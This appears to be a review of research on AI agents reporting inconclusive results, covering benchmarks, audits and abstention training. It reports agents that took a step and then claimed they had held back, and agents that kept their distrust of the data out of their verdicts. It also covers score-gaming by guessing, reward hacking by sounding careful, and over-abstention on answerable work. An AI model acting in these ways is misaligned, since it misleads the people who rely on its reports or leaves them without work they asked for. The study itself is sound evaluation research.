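A benchmark that checks answers against a fixed key can't detect any of this. Zhang and Li calculated the probability that a run that followed the reversed data would score higher than one that ignored them. It should be close to 1, but under the benchmark's scoring it was 0.11. A low figure was almost guaranteed because the key still held the old answer.

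The results for AI judges are more worrying, because the judges could read a shortened record of each analysis. The probability was 0.12 for a Claude Opus 5.5 judge and 0.10 for a GPT-5.6-Sol judge. Both had the old key and mostly graded whether answers matched it. When Zhang and Li told them that matching the key was not enough and that the agent's own analysis had to support the answer, the probabilities rose to 0.83 and 0.73.

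The agents' statements about support also helped identify answers that didn't follow the data. Agents claimed full support from the data in 84% of the runs that followed the reversed data, but in only 13% of those that kept the old answer. A tester should therefore ask for the answer and the degree of support separately, and compare them.

### When distrusting the data is right

A scientist who sees PAX7 expressed in blood vessel cells might reasonably conclude that someone has mixed up the columns, which is what had happened in these tests. It seems harsh to mark an agent down for reaching the same conclusion.

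*Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* gives the general rule that evidence should overturn a familiar answer when the likelihood ratio against that answer is greater than the prior odds in its favor. Suppose a biologist would give odds of 10,000 to 1 that the marker is PECAM1 rather than PAX7, and thinks that one file in 1,000 has swapped columns. Data favoring PAX7 are then about 1,000 times more probable if PAX7 is the marker, which still leaves odds of 10 to 1 for PECAM1, so the biologist should keep the old answer. But if the question is which cell type becomes more common in a disease, the biologist might start with odds of only 4 to 1 for the familiar answer. Equally strong contrary data would then leave odds of 250 to 1 against it.

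The objection is therefore strong for textbook facts and weak for most findings that would take a new study to establish. Zhang and Li reply that most runs that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict. Agents also followed biologically ordinary-looking reversals, such as a change in the proportions of cell types, only slightly more often than reversals overall (67% against 61%). If well-founded distrust were the main explanation, that gap should have been much larger.

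An agent that distrusts the data should say so in its verdict. On one question, Zhang and Li had altered the data to move a gene's activity from rod cells in the eye to cone cells. Sonnet 5 wrote only in its notes that the column looked mislabeled and that it had chosen rods from known biology. Someone who saw only the answer "rods" would think the data had confirmed it. A better report would say that the data contradict well-established knowledge, that a labeling error is likely, and that the dataset can't be used to test the question until someone checks the labels.

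None of this excuses the withdrawal results, since there an agent had no contrary data to distrust.

Testers can also study how prior knowledge affects an agent's verdicts without changing any measurements. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) proposes giving agents the same dataset with the exposure labeled as alcohol use, COVID-19 vaccination or just "exposure X". Any consistent difference between the verdicts must then come from the label.

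### Knowing when not to act

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies paired testing to a wider range of work, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software such as email, banking and travel booking. In each pair, one task has a single controlled change that makes it wrong to go ahead, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or two sources that disagree. About half of the pairs call for a report or a check, and the rest require the agent to change something, such as canceling a booking.

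The benchmark therefore checks what the agent does as well as what it says. For tasks that change something, the agent must explain why it is stopping and not have taken the critical step. In 2.6% of the runs where agents should have abstained, they took the step and then claimed to have held back. Seven models canceled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

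Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 17 models, passing 59.5% and 59.4% of pairs. Gemini went ahead correctly on 91% of the tasks it should have done and abstained correctly on 65% of the others, while the figures for Opus were 77% and 79%. Developers have since released much stronger models, so these scores are a poor guide to how current models perform.

Conflicting evidence is the category closest to an inconclusive analysis, and it was the hardest. Models passed an average of only 28% of those pairs, usually failing because they picked one source and carried on. In the three categories where the problem emerged only during the work, 74% of the failures came after the agent had seen the problem in a tool's output. The agents that noticed a missing gene and named it anyway behaved similarly.

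Liu and colleagues conclude that the ability to abstain is largely independent of the ability to do tasks. Within each model, passing the "go ahead" half of a pair was almost unrelated to passing the "stop" half (average correlation −0.10). But this is weak evidence about the ability to do tasks, because the "go ahead" score records only whether the agent proceeded, not how well it did the work.

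Another of their calculations points to some link. It uses a measure from signal detection theory,

*d*′ = *z*(share of "stop" tasks where the agent abstained) − *z*(share of "go ahead" tasks where it abstained),

where *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. A *d*′ of 0 means that the agent can't tell the two kinds of task apart. In the opening example, agent A has a *d*′ of about 1.8 and agent B has 0. The measure rose from 1.49 for Gemini 3 Flash to 2.06 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 1.37 for GPT-5.4 to 1.78 for GPT-5.5, but barely moved between two generations of DeepSeek models. More capable models in a family often do recognize more of the cases where they should stop, but a developer can't count on it.

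The same calculation separates this skill from caution. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had nearly equal *d*′ values, but Opus abstained much more readily. The two models mainly differ in how much evidence they require before drawing a conclusion, but their inconclusive rates alone would suggest a large difference in how well they judge evidence.

### An audit procedure

A team can test whether an agent's inconclusive reports are right by building its own pairs of datasets from past analyses in its field. It can start with datasets that clearly settle their questions and make altered copies of each. Deleting a crucial variable tests whether the agent recognizes an unanswerable question. Removing rows instead tests whether it reports an analysis as inconclusive in the strict sense, where the data are of the right kind but there are too few of them.

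In the email study, which had 4,000 customers per group and found a rise of 4 percentage points, the team could keep a random 400 customers from each group. About 40% of such samples would still show a significant rise, so the team has to recalculate the interval for each one and keep only samples whose interval includes both zero and the 2-point rise that matters.

The audit also needs cases where a positive claim would be false. *CONFIRM* (2026), a test for agents that analyze brain scans, contains 489 claims, 150 of them deliberately flawed. In some, the researchers shuffled the patients' diagnoses, so any difference between the groups is noise. In others, an effect found in one set of participants fails to appear in another. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) examined why agents still answered "yes" on data with no real relationship. In most cases, the agents had misread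 a high *p*-value as strong evidence or had tried several models and believed the most significant result. A team can read its own agent's failures to find out which of these mistakes it needs to fix.

These controls have to go through the agent's entire procedure, including any selection among results, as *Phantom Evidence* (2026) explains. Suppose an agent choosing among 100 options picks a given answer 90% of the time when that answer is right and 1% of the time when it is wrong. Its choice then has a likelihood ratio of 90. But if the agent tries many analyses and reports the best, it might pick the answer 10% of the time when it is wrong. The ratio would then be 9, and a control that skipped the selection step would miss the difference.

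The team should then run every version at least three times, starting fresh each time. When Liu and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 three times, its overall paired accuracy varied by only 2.5 percentage points, but its result changed on 16% of the tasks where it should have abstained. Kimi K2.5's result changed on 37% of those tasks. One run per task is enough to estimate a rough average, but not to determine which kinds of question the agent gets wrong.

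The team should also run several different models to tell whether the fault lies with the agent or the item. If every model calls a supposedly settled analysis inconclusive, the team should recheck the item before blaming the agents. Zhang and Li had to drop four of their 22 candidate items because the official answer was unsupported. If one model calls the analysis inconclusive in all its runs and the others never do, that model is probably too cautious. If the verdicts vary between runs of the same model, the model is unstable on that item.

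When calculating uncertainty, the team should group the versions of each dataset together. *CivicBench* does this for 156 of its 400 tasks, which are variants of 72 underlying problems.

The team should then mix the test cases into ordinary work, as the Houston laboratory did. Test files should have the same kinds of names, format and untidiness as real ones. The team also needs a private list of the planted cases, so that nobody acts on a false dataset. Later, the team can rerun some of the same cases labelled as tests. If the inconclusive rate changes, the team should trust the results from the hidden cases.

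Finally, the team should publish the full table of verdicts against what the data support. Here is an invented example with 50 cases of each kind:

| What the data support | Effect | Weak conclusion | Null result | Inconclusive | Unanswerable | Failed run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An effect that matters | 41 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| No effect that matters | 1 | 3 | 30 | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| Nothing yet, too few data | 4 | 12 | 19 | 14 | 0 | 1 |
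| Nothing, a key variable is missing | 8 | 4 | 2 | 21 | 14 | 1 |

This agent reported 53 of the 200 analyses as inconclusive, but only 14 of those reports were right. Another 21 of the 53 analyses were missing a key variable, so collecting more of the same data would be wasted effort. The agent also reported 19 analyses that had too little data as null results, which might lead someone to stop investigating a real effect. These faults need different fixes, and a reader can't detect any of them from the 26.5% inconclusive rate.

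The team should repeat the audit whenever someone changes the agent's instructions. When Liu and colleagues added a strict warning against proceeding with doubtful tasks, Gemini 3 Flash went from passing 40% of pairs to 63%. The same warning lowered Claude Opus 4.7's pass rate from 59% to 51%, because the model abstained on 41% of the tasks it should have done, up from 19%.

A small audit leaves the likelihood ratio very uncertain. With 100 cases of each kind, agent A's ratio of 11 has a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 26. With 20 of each kind and the same proportions, the interval would be about 1.6 to 77, so the agent's inconclusive reports could be nearly worthless or almost always right.

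## Scoring and training agents to report inconclusive results

An audit can show that an agent's inconclusive reports are unreliable, but fixing the agent usually means changing how developers score and train it. Most benchmarks give an agent no credit for admitting that it can't answer, so developers who train it for a high score will tend to teach it not to admit this.

### Why guessing wins

Suppose a benchmark gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, and an agent's best answer has probability *p* of being right. Answering earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns 0, so the agent should answer even if *p* is 1%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that this holds whatever the model believes about the possible answers.

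Suppose two agents each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The first abstains on those 40 and scores 60. The second guesses and scores about 70, but gives about 30 wrong answers. A developer who goes by score will pick the second. Kalai and colleagues think this kind of scoring is a major reason why models still make confident false statements after training, and they doubt that a few extra honesty tests will help while the main benchmarks reward guessing.

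### A stated confidence target

Their remedy is to write a confidence target *t* into the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. Answering is then better than abstaining when

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) > 0.

Multiplying by 1 − *t* gives *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*, so the break-even point is the stated target. The scoring scheme is Chow's rule written as a points system.

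| Target | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score if *p* = 0.6 | If *p* = 0.8 | If *p* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary scoring) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for the 75% confidence target, but their formula gives 3. This error doesn't affect their argument. With a penalty of 2, the break-even point would be 67%, so a model that was 70% sure would gain on average by answering, despite the instruction not to.

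With a target of 0.75, the guessing agent in the example falls from 70 points to −20, while the one that abstains stays at 60. Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to adopt such targets and state them openly. A harsher penalty favors a more cautious model, and a model can't adjust its caution to a penalty that testers keep secret. But the scoring rule only changes which agent scores best, and doesn't itself teach agents when to abstain. The small models that Moon tested barely adjusted to a stated threshold, so many agents would probably need training before they could follow one.

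### How benchmarks treat abstention

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they looked at give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers from 1 to 10, and its grading guide suggests that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing false statements.

BixBench, a set of computational biology analyses, includes "insufficient information" as an answer choice in one of its three scoring methods. The other two use free answers and a multiple-choice list without that option. In *Rethinking the AI Scientist*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) report that their agent scored 48.8% with free answers, 55.1% with the option and 64.4% without it. Removing the option raised the score by about 9 points, although the analyses were the same. A second model matched the agent's free answer to the list without seeing the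 analysis, and when it could no longer choose "insufficient information", some of its forced choices were right.

Every BixBench question has an expert's reference answer, so choosing "insufficient information" can only lose points. In the single-cell study by Zhang and Li, where the data were sometimes insufficient, adding a similar option did not reduce accuracy. Benchmarks need some questions for which this option is correct, or developers will learn to remove it.

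Newer biology benchmarks mostly don't test whether an agent reports an analysis as inconclusive when it should. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) replaces many multiple-choice questions with open ones and scores the answers for accuracy. One of its new question types comes close to asking for a good inconclusive report, because the agent has to explain why experts thought a study couldn't answer a research question. But the question includes the experts' verdict, so the agent never has to decide whether the study is suitable. *BixBench3* prescribes the method and output files for each analysis, which makes grading objective but leaves an agent no room to conclude that an analysis isn't worth doing.

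### Rewarding abstention during training

In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The simplest way to teach a model to abstain is to give abstaining its own score.

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, gave two small models 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and a separate reward *r* for "I don't know". Answering is worth 2*p* − 1 on average, so the break-even confidence is (1 + *r*)/2. The table shows the results on medical exam questions, as percentages of right, wrong and abstained:

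| Reward for abstaining | Break-even confidence | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training, option offered | – | 45 / 49 / 7 | 65 / 27 / 7 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

With a reward of 0.3 for abstaining, Granite stopped answering. That earned it 0.3 points a question, whereas the untrained model would have averaged about zero. Qwen did better, but its right and wrong answers each fell by about 17 percentage points compared with the untrained model, so roughly half of its extra abstentions were on questions it could have got right. Abstaining on questions it gets right half the time is consistent with the scoring, because the break-even confidence is 65%. The test had only about 100 questions, so these figures could easily be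 off by several percentage points.

The same method failed differently on open-ended math problems. Granite almost never wrote "I don't know" before training, so there were hardly any abstentions to reward, and it finished training without abstaining at all. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* points out a related problem with methods that compare each response with others to the same question. If every sampled response is an answer, increasing the penalty for answering lowers all the scores equally, so the model learns nothing about when to abstain.

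### Teaching abstention by example

A developer can overcome that obstacle by first training the model on examples of abstention. Jha and colleagues tested two versions of this training on Granite. One replaced a random 30% of the correct answers with "I don't know". The other, called R-Tuning, replaced answers only on questions the model had gotten wrong.

The random version worked better. After reinforcement learning on the math problems, that model got 35% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 39%, compared with 46% right and 54% wrong before any training. The R-Tuning model got 21% right and 34% wrong. Jha and colleagues say it did worse because it was already answering "I don't know" about 60% of the time when reinforcement learning began, and it never recovered.

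Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, compared examples with rewards on Llama 3.1 8B, using short factual questions from web searches:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, told to abstain when unsure | 39% | 55% | 6% | 59% |
| Examples (R-Tuning) | 25% | 18% | 57% | 43% |
| Reward of 1 for right, 0 otherwise | 56% | 44% | 0% | 44% |
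| Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 (TruthRL) | 35% | 12% | 54% | 25% |
| KARL | 43% | 17% | 41% | 28% |

KARL changes the reward for abstaining according to whether the model seems able to answer the question. Abstaining gets the same penalty as a wrong answer if any of the model's sampled answers is correct, and a full point if none is. An initial stage trains mainly for accuracy, so that the model learns to answer the questions it can before it learns to abstain on the rest.

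Gao and colleagues' claim that KARL reduces errors without sacrificing accuracy holds when KARL is compared with the untrained model, but training for accuracy alone produced 56% right answers, nearly 14 points more than KARL. KARL also uses a lenient test of what a model knows. It penalizes abstaining if at least one of eight tries is right, and a model that is right only 20% of the time has an 83% chance of passing that test. This is a poor rule for research, because a conclusion that is wrong four times in five should rarely be reported as a finding.

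### When training silences the model

Granite's collapse into always abstaining is a known hazard. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can happen even when the scoring rule is right for a perfectly rational agent.

If the training questions are hard enough that answering all of them loses points on average, training pushes the model towards abstaining. The model uses much of the same machinery to decide whether to answer each question, so it also starts abstaining on questions it could answer correctly. Once it almost never answers, it rarely gets the rewards that would teach it to answer those questions. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, but Che and colleagues prove that the penalty's pull fades at the same rate as the reward signal. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from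 negative towards zero, which looks like progress.

Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with 500 questions that it answered reliably. Within ten training steps, the median probability that it would answer one of them fell from 1.000 to below 0.01. When forced to answer, it still got 94% to 97% right. In a single run, a 7B model stopped answering just as quickly and only partly recovered after about 6,000 steps. The small model didn't stop answering in a control run that removed the reward signal from the hard questions.

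A common way of computing the training signal also distorts the penalty for wrong answers. It rescales the scores within each group of sampled responses, and when few of those responses give an answer, this erases the difference between a penalty of 1 and a penalty of 9. The model then learns to answer whenever it is more than 50% confident, whatever threshold the developer intended.

Che and colleagues recommend that the model answer every question during training and report a confidence score, and that the developer apply the confidence threshold only when people use the model. The training reward adds points for a right answer to the Brier score, 1 − (*outcome* − *confidence*)², where the outcome is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The points for a right answer have to be large enough to keep the model from answering wrongly on purpose. Under the Brier score alone, a model that is right 40%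 of the time and reports 40% confidence averages 0.76, while one that deliberately answers wrongly and reports 0% confidence scores 1, the maximum.

With this reward, the small model's coverage rose from 47% to about 80% and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. The evidence is still narrow because Che and colleagues chose questions hard enough to cause the collapse, used one family of models, and read the confidence from the model's internal state instead of asking the model to state it.

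### Control at answer time

If the threshold is set outside the model, a developer may not need to train the model to abstain. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*. They compared methods at the same coverage (the share of questions answered), because a model can lower its error rate just by answering fewer questions.

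They took three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. Their filter was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations and estimates whether its answer is right. The table gives the average error rate among answered questions, with each filter set to answer as many questions as the trained method in its row:

| Abstention training | Trained model | Original model with filter | Accuracy-trained model with filter |
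|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO (variable rewards) | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

A filter can make a model abstain based on how much its sampled answers differ in meaning. TruthRL beat this filter on the original model, but mainly because its training had also made the model better at answering. With both methods, about 84% of abstentions were on questions the original model would have got wrong, and the rest were on questions it would have got right.

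The filter is also easier to adjust, because a developer only has to change a number. When Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with abstention rewards from −0.5 to 0.5, its coverage moved by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine settings.

A filter can still fail on unfamiliar questions. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* trained a separate selector to judge Qwen3-14B's answers. Compared with a simpler calibrated filter, the selector raised the share of trivia questions answered from 20% to 31% and cut the error rate among those answers from 23% to 14.5%. None of the four reinforcement-learning variants consistently beat the others. But on a second set of questions, 43% of the answers the selector let through were wrong, and under the stated penalties the system would have scored better by never answering.

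*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu et al., 2026) found that models already contain much of the information needed to decide whether to answer. In each of ten models, a small set of components, typically about 5% of the total, pushes towards answering or abstaining. The push to answer builds up in the early layers, and the later push to abstain is often too weak to reverse it. A small classifier that read these components made the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own preference did, with 2.5 times fewer false abstentions. The classifier needs access to the model's internals, which most users of commercial models don't have.

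Developers without that access can change the agent's tools. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested a search tool that returned a refusal instead of irrelevant passages when a question was unanswerable. For Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5, the refusal raised abstention on those questions from 24% to 84%, while an instruction in the prompt raised it only to 32%. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the refusal raised abstention only from 1.4% to 3.2%, while the instruction raised it to 17%. Developers therefore have to test each control on the model they use, and the tool has to be able to detect unanswerable questions.

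### Stopping agents from avoiding hard work

If agents lose nothing by reporting inconclusive results, they have an incentive to do so too often. Che and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark of factual knowledge, with a penalty of 1 for each error, on which at least 33 frontier models scored below zero. A program that always abstained would have scored zero and beaten all of them. Similarly, a forensic examiner who always answered "inconclusive" would get a perfect score in a study that counts inconclusives as correct.

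The problem is worse for research agents because how sure they can be depends on the work they do. Suppose the target is 0.9 and a full analysis would make the agent 95% sure of the right answer. Finishing earns 0.5 points on average, and giving up at the start earns 0. If training also deducts more than half a point for computing time, the agent's best policy is to do nothing and report that the evidence is inconclusive. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) rewards a model for stopping partway through its reasoning, and the size of that reward controls how often it stops. A developer training research agents would have to set the reward very carefully.

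The most direct way to stop an agent from abstaining too often is to penalize abstaining. If a correct answer scores 1 and an error scores −9, a flat penalty of 1 for abstaining lowers the break-even confidence for answering from 90% to 80%. But the penalty also applies when an agent correctly reports that a question is unsettled, which pushes it towards weak claims. *TIAR* (2026) derives a reward for abstaining that depends on *p*, the share of attempts at a question that the model gets right. The reward is the expected loss avoided minus the expected gain given up, which is 1 − 2*p* when right and wrong answers score 1 and −1. Abstaining therefore loses 0.8 points on a question that the model gets right 90% of the time and earns 0.8 on one it gets right 10% of the time. This method works only if someone can mark the attempts.

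Credit for partial findings gives an agent a reason to start a hard analysis. In the reminder example, an agent could earn points for showing that the effect is below 6 percentage points, even if it can't tell whether reminders help. The person who requested the analysis should decide beforehand which partial findings are useful, so that the agent can't earn points for trivial ones.

The third remedy is to reward the agent for naming what would settle the question. *HopRefusalBench* (2026), a set of 889 unanswerable questions that take several steps of reasoning, gives full credit only if the agent identifies the step that fails, and labels vague refusals "pseudo-refusals". *RefusalBench* (2025) multiplies a score for refusing the right questions by the share of refusals with the right reason, so a score of 0.8 and a share of 50% give 0.4. It also reports how often a model refuses answerable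 questions. A plausible request for "more data" is easy to write, so a grader needs a way to check it. With simulated data, the tester can supply what the agent asked for and see whether it settles the question.

These remedies work best together. Here is an invented scheme for cases where the tester knows what the data support:

| Report | Data settle the question | Data don't settle it |
|---|---|---|
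| Right conclusion | 1 | −3 |
| Wrong conclusion | −3 | −3 |
| "Inconclusive" with no details | −1 | 0 |
| Inconclusive, with a correct interval | −1 | 0.5 |
| The same, and names what would settle it | −1 | 1 |

A correct guess that the evidence doesn't support loses as many points as a wrong conclusion. If the data settle half of the questions, an agent that always writes a bare "inconclusive" averages −0.5, one that always writes a detailed inconclusive report averages 0, and one that gets everything right averages 1. If an agent can write the detailed report and its conclusions are right whenever the data settle the question, it should state a conclusion when it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that the data settle the question.

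### From short questions to long analyses

Nearly all of the training results come from short questions with a known answer, and the unanswerable questions are usually simple too. One test set used in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) consists of grade-school math problems with one variable removed, so there is only one gap to notice. A research agent, by contrast, makes many decisions and may find evidence against continuing halfway through its work.

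*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents stop or change course when an analysis becomes invalid, using 97 long analyses, mostly of factory problems. For example, an agent might have to check whether a measuring gauge is precise enough before it looks for the causes of defects. If the gauge fails, that analysis is invalid and the agent should stop or take another route. The benchmark pairs each such decision with one at the same step where the data pass the check. On these matched decisions, 13 models continued correctly 92% of the time when the data passed, but stopped or changed course correctly only 19% of the time when the data failed.

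The 19% figure is harsh because it counts running a forbidden calculation as an error even if the report doesn't use the result. When experts read a sample of reports from 11 of the agents, they estimated that the reports relied on invalid evidence in 47% of these cases (interval 31% to 61%). That rate is still high, and ignorance doesn't explain all of the errors. Agents reported the correct value for the check in 272 cases where they should not have continued, but they still took the wrong route in 201 of them. Training a model to say "I don't know" about facts it can't recall may do little to help an agent that has the relevant number but doesn't act on it.

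Peng and colleagues also told the agents that justified stopping counted as completing the task. Averaged over the 13 models, correct decisions not to continue rose from 19% to 32%, while correct decisions to continue fell by 1 point. Claude Fable 5.1's correct decisions not to continue rose from 17% to 44%, with no drop in correct decisions to continue. The top-ranked agent's correct decisions not to continue rose from 23% to 79%, but its correct decisions to continue fell from 82% to 67%. The benchmark has far more cases where continuing is correct, so this agent gained about 29 correct decisions and lost about 37. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse an invalid conclusion is than an unfinished analysis.

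The argument about guessing also applies to agents, because it needs only a score and a probability of being right, but the best rewards and thresholds probably don't carry over. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" are incomplete categories, and a long report can contain many claims that are wrong to different degrees. Zhang and colleagues leave tests on agents to future work.

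A developer can't reward correct conclusions when nobody knows the truth, and Laurent and colleagues note that the outcomes of real research can be hard or impossible to verify. The developer can instead train the agent on simulated data and on questions that later work has settled, or have a language model judge whether the report follows from the evidence. Using a judge is riskier. Che and colleagues calculate that a judge that gives credit for hedged wording weakens the incentive to report confidence honestly. An agent could then earn points by sounding careful. A safer reward would depend on things a program can check, such as whether the agent ran the required tests, whether its interval is correct and whether its verdict follows the rule it wrote down beforehand.
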